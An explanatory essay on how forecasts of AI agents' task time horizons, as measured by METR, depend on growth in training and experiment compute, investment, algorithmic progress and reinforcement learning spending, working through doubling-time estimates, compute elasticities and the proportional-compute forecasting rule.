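# How forecasts of AI agent time horizons depend on growth in compute and investment

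## The time horizon trend and the inputs that grew alongside it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizons of the best models had grown exponentially since 2019. Forecasters now extend that trend to estimate when agents will complete month-long software tasks on their own.

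Over the same years, AI developers multiplied the computing power that goes into their models and their spending on it. Extrapolating the time horizon trend is reasonable if horizons grow as time passes and methods mature, but if they grow because compute and spending grow, the trend will continue only as long as those inputs keep growing fast enough.

### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled contractors with about five years' experience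 on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and estimated it for 21 tasks that had no usable human time. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt as a success or failure.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to that fall, separately for each model:

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *β* · log₂( *h* / *t* )

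Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are fitted to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For a model with *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.6, the curve gives a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. It reaches 80% at 24 minutes, a fifth of the model's 50% horizon. That ratio is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with nearly the same doubling time (204 days against 207). The similar doubling times are weaker confirmation than they look, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a note on the measure's limitations,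 which also says that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very hard tasks.

METR explains how to interpret the measure on its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the code, and an experienced employee would often need much less. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 (horizon about 2 hours 17 minutes) succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Each attempt also has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Every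 published horizon was therefore measured under some inference budget, the tokens or money a model may use on one attempt.

### The trend up to November 2026

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and its o3 reached 110 minutes in spring 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. o3, the newest model, was clearly above the line, an early hint that the pace had picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published that August, estimates a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025.

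In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated recent models' time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* left the long-run doubling time unchanged but gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

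These growth rates differ more than their doubling times suggest. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months gives a factor of 10.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
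| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10× |

The last two rows are based on different tasks, and the choice of tasks alone can change the doubling time by as much as the rows differ, so they don't establish a slowdown. With the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. With every suite, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period from 2019.

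Any one model's horizon is much less certain than the slope of the trend. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy for AI, all the horizons rise together and the slope barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while an error as large as the differences between individual people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

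Long horizons are the least reliably measured, because few tasks are long enough to test them and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also affect long horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, its estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. By May, METR was marking any estimate above 16 hours on that task suite as unreliable.

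The date at which agents are forecast to reach a given time horizon depends much more on the doubling time, and so on whatever drives it, than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example using OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one work-month, which they set at 167 hours, would then be eight doublings away, or 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

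One measurement problem affects the slope of the time horizon trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from the pattern of successes, then compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rises with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1 at the end of 2024. Some of the horizon growth in those two years probably comes from measuring difficulty in human time, so comparisons with compute growth should discount it a little. This effect cannot explain the pace of growth since then, because the best models' horizons are now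 above that range.

### What went into the models

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, has the longest record of these inputs. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers use it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. This second stage teaches the model to complete long tasks. Kwa and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the leading language models since GPT-2 at a factor of at least 10,000, and cited a doubling time of 6 to 10 months.

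Developers also use compute for experiments, which are trial runs that test ideas and never become products. Training compute and experiment compute together make up research compute. Experiments, and the researchers who design them, produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield a more capable model from the same training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these methods. Compute can therefore lengthen the time horizon through training the model or through experiments that improve training methods.

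Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A larger inference budget lets an agent think longer, check its work and try again within a single attempt, and models such as o1 and o3 were built to make use of that. Running models for customers also takes up chips that could otherwise be used for research.

Capital funds all of these inputs by paying for chips, data centres, electricity and salaries. Its effect is delayed by the lead time between deciding to build computing capacity and deploying a model that uses it. Better models in turn bring in revenue and attract more investment. Nguyen and Fithian remark that METR's own chart has presumably convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. If so, growth in horizons is one cause of growth in compute, and the two would be correlated even if compute did little to lengthen horizons.

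### Two straight lines

Compute grew by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Over much the same six years, the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or about 12 doublings. Both grew roughly exponentially and at similar rates, which is the starting point for the argument that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. But because they grew so similarly, the historical record provides little evidence about whether that argument is right.

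Suppose compute goes through *g* doublings a year and the horizon through *b*. Let *e* be the number of horizon doublings that follow from one doubling of compute, by whatever route, and *m* the number that arrive each year regardless of compute. Then

*b* = *e* · *g* + *m*

We can measure *b* and *g* from past data, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, *e* and *m*. A pure calendar forecast sets *e* to zero, and a pure input forecast sets *m* to zero. If *b* and *g* both equal 2, the calendar forecast (*e* = 0, *m* = 2), the input forecast (*e* = 1, *m* = 0) and an even split (*e* = 0.5, *m* = 1) all fit the past equally well. More years of steady growth will not show which is right, because each year gives the same equation.

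The forecasts part once *g* changes. Imagine that compute and horizon have each grown fourfold a year and that the horizon now stands at 16 hours. Two years on:

| Growth in compute from now on | Calendar forecast | Input forecast |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 4× a year | 256 hours | 256 hours |
| drops to 2× a year | 256 hours | 64 hours |

In the second row the calendar forecast reaches a work-month after 1.7 years and the input forecast after 3.4.

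Even the shape of the curve over time is uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four reasonable models that fit METR's data about equally well but whose forecasts differ sharply. METR prefers a plain exponential and has seen no sign of growth levelling off, but it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data imply very different ceilings. Time horizons measured in 2026 would not show the effect of a compute limit that starts to slow growth in 2029.

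A second equation requires cases in which compute varies but the date does not, or in which the two growth rates diverge.

Model families offer the first kind of case. A developer often trains a small, a medium and a large model at about the same time with about the same methods, so the differences between their time horizons almost entirely reflect compute. These differences give the compute elasticity of the horizon, which is the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in training compute with algorithms held fixed. If ten times the compute doubled the horizon, the elasticity would be 0.3, and in the example above the growth of training runs would directly explain 0.6 of the 2 yearly doublings. If the small model was trained on the large one's output, it benefited indirectly from the large one's compute, and the elasticity comes out too low. Because the comparison holds algorithms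 fixed, it also leaves out the second route, in which compute is used to run the experiments that improve algorithms. The horizon could therefore depend heavily on compute in the long run even if the elasticity is low.

Periods when compute and time horizons grew at different rates would be more informative, but there are few of them. Kwa and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis which found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, much faster than it has grown lately. But the measured horizons begin with GPT-2 in 2019, so nobody can check whether they also grew faster in that period. The years since 2024 are more useful, because horizon growth sped up markedly. If total training compute did not speed up to match, the two growth rates do not keep a fixed ratio, and something else must explain the difference, such as a shift of spending towards reinforcement learning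 or AI systems that speed up the research itself. Even this test is imprecise, because the compute behind a model reflects decisions made well before its release. An actual slowdown in compute would provide much stronger evidence, but it would come too late for anyone who needs the forecast beforehand.

METR's 2025 extrapolation projected a one-month time horizon in around mid-2029. METR's researchers said the error bars left out future changes in the trend, which, together with doubts about real-world tasks, made up most of their uncertainty. In an appendix, they said it was unclear whether there was capacity to expand training or inference compute by many more orders of magnitude within five years. They expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss, because better algorithms have historically reduced the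 compute needed for a given level of performance. They did not quantify either effect.

The second half of that judgement is less reassuring if algorithmic progress also depends on compute. The same appendix lists compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research. If compute for experiments is the scarcer of the two, a chip shortage would also slow the search for algorithms meant to compensate for it.

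## The argument that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth

In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and METR researcher Joel Becker estimated how much limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derives the rule that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. The rule sets *m* to zero in the equation *b* = *e* · *g* + *m*, which means that only compute lengthens horizons.

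### From compute to horizon

One equation turns compute into a horizon:

*Y* = *F*( *A* · *C* )

*Y* is the 50% time horizon in minutes, *C* is training compute in FLOP, and *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress. *F* is whatever function converts effective compute, *A* · *C*, into a horizon. *A* must account for cases like one in the forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, in which Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took roughly as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

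A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*

This is a standard model of innovation in economics, which Charles Jones published in 1995. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises over calendar time *t*, the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* sets how much additional experiments help. If *λ* is 1, twice the experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement; if it is lower, the gain is smaller, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the *β* in METR's logistic curve.) Dividing both sides by *A* makes the two effects easier to see:

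growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

More experiments raise the growth rate of algorithms, and every improvement already made lowers it.

To connect the two equations, Whitfill and colleagues take logarithms of the first and differentiate with respect to time. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the growth of effective compute is the growth of *C* plus the growth of *A*:

growth of *Y* = *γ* · ( growth of *C* + growth of *A* )

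Here *γ* is the compute elasticity of the horizon. Growth is measured on a log scale, so doublings per year are a convenient unit. This step uses only calculus and holds for any smooth *F*, so *γ* can still change as compute grows.

The growth of *A* still needs explaining. Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve very fast, *A*^*β* outgrows *E*^*λ* and progress slows down. If they improve slowly, *E*^*λ* pulls ahead and progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where the two rise equally fast:

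growth of *A* = ( *λ* / *β* ) · growth of *E*

Ideas get harder to find, so steady algorithmic progress requires experiment compute that keeps growing. If experiment compute stays constant, progress gradually fades. Most of the disagreement about whether horizon growth is proportional to compute growth is about this claim.

Finally, the authors assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute. Both then grow as fast as the total:

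growth of *Y* = *γ* · ( 1 + *λ* / *β* ) · growth of ( *C* + *E* )

In the brackets, the 1 is the contribution of larger training runs and *λ*/*β* is the contribution of better algorithms. Both are multiplied by the same growth rate, so halving that rate halves the total. The table shows the calculation with two values from the paper, *γ* = 0.454 and *λ*/*β* = 0.95.

| | Research compute grows 4× a year | Research compute grows 2× a year |
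|---|---|---|
| Doublings of training compute per year | 2 | 1 |
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Doublings of effective compute per year | 3.9 | 1.95 |
| Doublings of the horizon per year | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |

The 6.8 months in the middle column is almost exactly METR's long-run doubling time. This is encouraging, but both parameters are uncertain enough that the match is probably partly luck.

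The rule also holds only if *γ* is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is because, from 2019 to 2025, METR's horizons grew at a constant rate and OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate. They estimated the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and figures from the research group Epoch AI, converting dollars into FLOP with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily and at what price. If both growth rates are constant and the equations are right, *γ* must also be constant, which makes the relationship a power law, *Y* = *K* · (*A* · *C*)^*γ*, because only power laws have a constant elasticity.

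The two trends by themselves would fit a forecast based only on calendar time as well as they fit the rule. The equations exclude such a forecast because they have no term for anything that improves with time alone, so the case for the rule has to come from its premises.

### Measuring the compute elasticity

If *F* is a power law, models that share algorithms should lie on a straight line with slope *γ* when log horizon is plotted against log training compute. A family of models with better algorithms should lie on a higher, parallel line.

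Whitfill and colleagues looked for this pattern in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same training methods throughout, with little distillation from large models to small ones. The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from benchmark scores.

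The imputation method comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It uses estimates of how long a benchmark's questions take people to find the horizon that would predict a model's average score. On METR's tasks, the results were always within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. But the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. This is a problem for this test because the smallest and largest models are the most likely to have horizons far from the median, and they also have the most influence on the slope.

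The paper gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the combinations (R² = 0.906). The lines levelled off somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models got larger, whereas frontier developers have probably kept it steadier. To adjust for this, the paper used the 2022 Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's training loss from its size and the amount of data, to calculate each model's loss and then the least compute that could have achieved it. With this adjustment, R² rose to 0.949.

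The resulting elasticity is about 0.454. With algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the training compute.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits a line across models of different dates and developers instead, and gets a slope of 0.694 with an R² of 0.73. This slope should be steeper than the one within families, because later models had better algorithms as well as more compute. However, the slope falls to 0.509 when only the four GPT models are included, which suggests that better algorithms explain little of it, though four models are too few to support a firm conclusion. Horizons in the post's sample also correlated better with release date than with training compute, which seems to favor the calendar forecast. A reply under the post attributes this partly to METR's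 focus on frontier models, and suggests that compute would predict horizons much better in a sample with models of all sizes.

The elasticity also yields an estimate of algorithmic progress. Dividing horizon growth by *γ* gives the growth of effective compute, and subtracting the growth of training compute leaves the growth of *A*. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this at about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. They note that this is close to an earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, equivalent to progress of 2.7× a year, though almost any plausible figure would be consistent with such a wide interval.

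*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses these numbers to divide horizon growth between better algorithms and training compute. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth and training compute for 54%. Given the interval on algorithmic progress, the algorithmic share could be between 31% and 71%. Tadepalli's two cross-checks fall within that range. Using Ho and Besiroglu's estimate of algorithmic progress gives 40%, and using a capability index that combines many benchmarks, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives 52%.

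Under this split, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by at least 27%, half of the 54% attributed to training compute. The cut would be 27% if algorithms kept improving at the same pace regardless of compute, and 50% if algorithmic progress depended entirely on experiment compute. The Llama and Qwen test cannot narrow this range because it holds algorithms fixed.

### Whether the elasticity is constant

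An R² of 0.949 is weaker support for a straight line than it sounds, because a straight line fits most steadily rising curves quite well over four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not treat their result as decisive, since it comes from only two families and there are signs of diminishing returns. They also point out that the result cannot distinguish their theory from others with a constant elasticity.

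As a robustness check, they let the elasticity fall as compute grows. This fitted the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and lengthened the projected delays. The delay to a one-week horizon, for example, rose from two years to seven. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth causes a longer delay. If returns are diminishing, the delays in their main forecast are a lower bound.

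But a falling elasticity is hard to reconcile with the historical record, because it should have slowed horizon growth as compute grew steadily, and horizon growth has instead sped up. To address this, the paper re-estimates *λ*/*β* so that the predicted horizons match past horizons as closely as possible. The flattening could also be specific to these two families or a result of the imputation.

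There is also an argument for the opposite curve. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR finds it plausible that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. Horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. A power law cannot produce an infinite horizon from finite compute, so *F* would eventually have to bend upwards, and the delays would be an upper bound. METR adds that there is little data on how sharp the bend would be.

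A bigger problem with using 0.454 today is that both model families came out in 2024, before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. The small and large models in each family differ almost entirely in pretraining compute, so the slope measures the return to pretraining. *C* counts all training operations equally, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve performance on long tasks more or less than one spent on pretraining. One commenter on the forum post noticed that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both trained with reinforcement learning, sit above a line through the GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The two families also use similar transformer designs from the same year, so their similar slopes are weak evidence about whether *γ* stays the same when algorithms change substantially.

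### Researchers as a second input

In the main version of the theory, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This is not literally true, since people design the experiments, but the paper argues that compute is the bottleneck, so more researchers, human or AI, would add little. The paper acknowledges that it rules out software-only acceleration by assumption.

In an appendix, they add researchers, *L*, by replacing *E* in the second equation with *E*^(1 − *α*) · *L*^*α*, where *α* is the weight on researchers. They use an *α* of 0.67 and staff growth at OpenAI of 1.6× a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues at the same rate, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slows along with compute, which is plausible because the same investment pays for both, horizon growth is again proportional to compute growth.

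Both inputs to that calculation are open to question. They draw on an analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which Tadepalli reads as giving compute, not researchers, a weight of about two thirds. Tadepalli also puts OpenAI's staff growth at 2.3× a year. The table gives the result for each combination of inputs, assuming research compute had been growing 4× a year.

| Weight on researchers | Staff growth per year | Fall in horizon growth when compute growth halves |
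|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.6× | 43% |
| 0.67 | 2.3× | 39% |
| 0.33 | 1.6× | 47% |
| 0.33 | 2.3× | 45% |

The answer depends much more on how easily researchers can substitute for compute than on who is right, which barely affects it. The formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 1, a middling value. Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate it from data on AI companies, and Tadepalli reports that they got two very different results. When they counted only experiments at frontier scale, the estimate was roughly zero. This would mean that research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so hiring couldn't make up for scarce compute and the simple rule would be about right. When they counted all research compute, they got 2.58, which would make researchers a good substitute. A compute slowdown would then do much less harm, and AI systems that do research might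 make up for it entirely.

The ratio *λ*/*β* is also uncertain. The paper making this argument uses 0.95. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill, 2026) estimates about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that the inputs caused all of the progress. Comparing horizons with compute has the same weakness, since those two series also rose steadily. As long as compute is the only input, an error in *λ*/*β* doesn't affect the forecast, which uses only the historical ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. The error matters once other inputs are included.

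### How developers divide their compute

The rule also assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute. In another appendix, Whitfill and colleagues work out the error if the shares change. The error disappears if training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, or if compute is already split so that moving a little from one use to the other would not change horizon growth. They find both conditions plausible.

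The second one looks implausible given their own numbers. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, a balanced split would give about half of research compute to training, but in their check for diminishing returns they assume that training gets a tenth. That assumption is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, based on media reports, that OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, reach a similar conclusion with new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rule therefore depends on training and experiments growing equally fast, which the split at one point in time cannot establish.

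If they don't grow equally fast, a developer short of compute could move some of it from experiments to training. The authors' equations give a sense of how much this would help. Raising training's share from 10% to 20% would eventually make the horizon about 30% longer than the rule predicts. Going all the way to a balanced split would make it about 60% longer, after which further shifts do harm. That is less than one doubling, so reallocation could soften a slowdown but not offset one that lasts for years. (It is a little odd that developers leave so much on the table. Perhaps experiments are worth more to them than a ratio of 0.95 implies.)

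By 2026, some research compute was also being used to run coding agents, which the equations leave out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute is not used for training or experiments. If the agents' share keeps growing, compute for training and experiments will grow more slowly than total research compute, and the effect on horizons will depend on how much the agents contribute to research.

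### How quickly algorithms respond

The proportional rule describes a steady state, and algorithmic progress takes time to reach a new one after compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues say the half-life of this adjustment is months, and they ignore the adjustment. Close to the steady state, their second equation makes the half-life equal to the doubling time of experiment compute divided by *λ*. If experiment compute doubles every six months and *λ* is 1, the half-life is six months. If compute growth halves, the half-life becomes a year, or two years if *λ* is also 0.5 instead of 1.

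During the adjustment, algorithms improve faster than the rule implies, because new ideas are not yet as hard to find as they will become. If compute growth halves, this extra progress eventually equals about six months of horizon growth at the new, slower pace when *λ* = 1, and about a year when *λ* = 0.5. Ignoring the adjustment therefore slightly overstates delays, which matters little for delays of several years.

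It matters more if compute stops growing altogether. The rule then predicts that horizon growth stops at once, whereas in the underlying equation algorithmic progress slows gradually. With *λ* = 1 and compute that had been growing 4× a year, algorithmic progress would still be at 42% of its old pace after one year and 27% after two.

The paper also assumes that developers turn new compute into deployed models instantly, though it acknowledges that there must be some delay. Including this delay postpones the effect of a slowdown without changing its size.

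### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

The first equation multiplies *A* and *C*, which assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. Published criticism bears most directly on this assumption. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it by training small language models with and without various historical improvements. Most of the improvements helped by less than a factor of two, but the benefit of switching to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extrapolated to the scale of frontier models in 2023, two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the logarithmic gains they could account for. These were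 the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and training data that came with the Chinchilla results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* illustrates the difference by drawing capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. An algorithm that helps equally at all scales raises the whole line, while one that helps more at large scales makes the line steeper. A developer with a small budget gains less from the second kind.

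Cunningham and colleagues accept the criticism and call the simple product of algorithms and training compute misspecified. As an extreme alternative they consider

capability = min( *A*, *C* ) · *C*

where better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. Once *A* overtakes *C*, capability equals *C*² and depends on compute alone. If compute stops growing, capability stops too, however clever the researchers are.

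This criticism makes horizons more dependent on compute. In the extreme version, once algorithms are ahead of compute, halving compute growth halves capability growth even if algorithmic progress needs no experiment compute. Horizon growth would then stay proportional to compute growth even if the premise about researchers were false, and it would stop immediately rather than gradually if compute were frozen.

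Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less gloomy explanation for the dependence on scale: developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to keep scaling. If compute became scarce for a long time, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, and the dependence might weaken. No frontier developer has had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute, so there is little evidence for or against this.

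It is also unclear how much of the 88% applies to time horizons. The switch to transformers contributed far more than the change in data balance, and it happened before GPT-2, the first model in METR's series. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one without several later refinements and found that the refinements' benefit hardly changed with scale. The simple product may therefore be a reasonable approximation for the years since 2019, at least for pretraining. But the experiments used models of up to 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and did not cover reinforcement learning.

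### Constant growth before and after 2024

Whitfill and colleagues derived a constant elasticity from steady growth in both horizons and compute. METR has since found that horizons now grow much faster than they did before 2024. Tadepalli combines the 46% share for algorithms with the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2023, although the share comes from an analysis based on the slower, longer trend.

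If the elasticity stays at 0.454 and training compute grows 4.5× a year, a horizon doubling time of 131 days requires algorithms to improve about 16× a year. The 89-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2024 requires more than 100×. The first rate is inside the very wide interval estimated for algorithmic progress, and the second is far outside it. Unless training compute grew much faster than 4.5× a year, either algorithms improved faster than anyone has measured in pretraining, or training compute now lengthens horizons by more than it did for Llama and Qwen.

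## Whether reinforcement learning spending explains the faster trend since 2024

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, the faster trend since 2024 should have come with faster growth in compute, but there is little sign that it did. Horizons grew about 3.3× a year on the long-run trend and now grow about 10× a year, while research compute at leading developers seems to have kept growing 3–4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's compute and horizons rose with nearly the same slope from 2018 to 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from 2025, still put growth in total training compute at about 4× a year.

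Under the proportional rule, *e* is simply the number of horizon doublings per doubling of compute. The table shows how it changes.

| Growth in research compute per year | *e* when horizons grow 3.3× a year | *e* when horizons grow 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.09 | 2.10 |
| 3.5× | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| 4× | 0.86 | 1.66 |

The horizon used to double about once for each doubling of compute, and now it doubles nearly twice. For *e* to have stayed the same, compute would have had to grow about 11× a year.

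Either compute has become about twice as effective at lengthening horizons, or something else has added about 1.6 doublings a year to the growth predicted by the old relationship. A slowdown in compute growth would affect horizons differently in each case. Suppose compute growth halves on a log scale, from 3.5× a year to 1.9×. If *e* is now 1.84, horizon growth falls to 3.2× a year. If *e* is still 0.95 and the extra growth doesn't depend on total compute, horizon growth falls only to 5.5× a year, for as long as the extra growth lasts.

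Many forecasters think the extra growth comes from reinforcement learning and will be temporary.

### Why the boost would be temporary

The argument has five steps:

1. When developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute.
2. Developers could therefore multiply it many times over while barely raising the total.
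3. This lengthened horizons faster than growth in total compute would have done.
4. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.
5. Horizon growth then falls back to its old rate, although horizons keep the ground they gained.

Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 10× a year, while the total grows 4×. In units where the first year's total is 100:

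| Year | Total | Reinforcement learning | Left for pretraining | Share of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 390 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 | 6% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 1,000 | 5,400 | 16% |
| 4 | 25,600 | 10,000 | 15,600 | 39% |
| 5 | 102,400 | 100,000 | 2,400 | 98% |

Growth in reinforcement learning spending has little effect on pretraining for four years. In the fifth year, pretraining would have to shrink by 85%, so reinforcement learning spending has to grow more slowly before then.

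Reinforcement learning compute actually grew much faster at first. OpenAI said that it trained o3, released four months after o1, with ten times o1's compute, almost certainly referring to the reinforcement learning stage. At that pace, reinforcement learning would go from 1% of training compute to half in under nine months. Epoch AI concluded that if the pace continued, reinforcement learning would catch up with total training compute by about 2026. Growth in reinforcement learning compute would then drop to about 4× a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow down too.

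Reinforcement learning spending would probably have to grow 10× every four months, rather than 10× a year, to produce a boost of the observed size. At 10× a year, it grows by only 1.3 doublings a year more than the total, and each of those extra doublings would have to add 1.2 doublings of the time horizon. That is more than two and a half times the elasticity that Whitfill and colleagues measured for pretraining. At 10× every four months, there are eight extra doublings a year, and each needs to add only 0.2. But reinforcement learning can outgrow the total that fast for only a year or two before it runs out of room, and the faster trend has lasted almost three years.

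### How small the starting share was

The share of training compute that initially went to reinforcement learning is known only roughly. Epoch AI's best evidence was DeepSeek's R1, an open model with benchmark scores close to o1's. Its reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. At that share, reinforcement learning compute could have grown by much less than tenfold without an increase in total training compute. But the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and R1's reinforcement learning compute was less than 1% of that.

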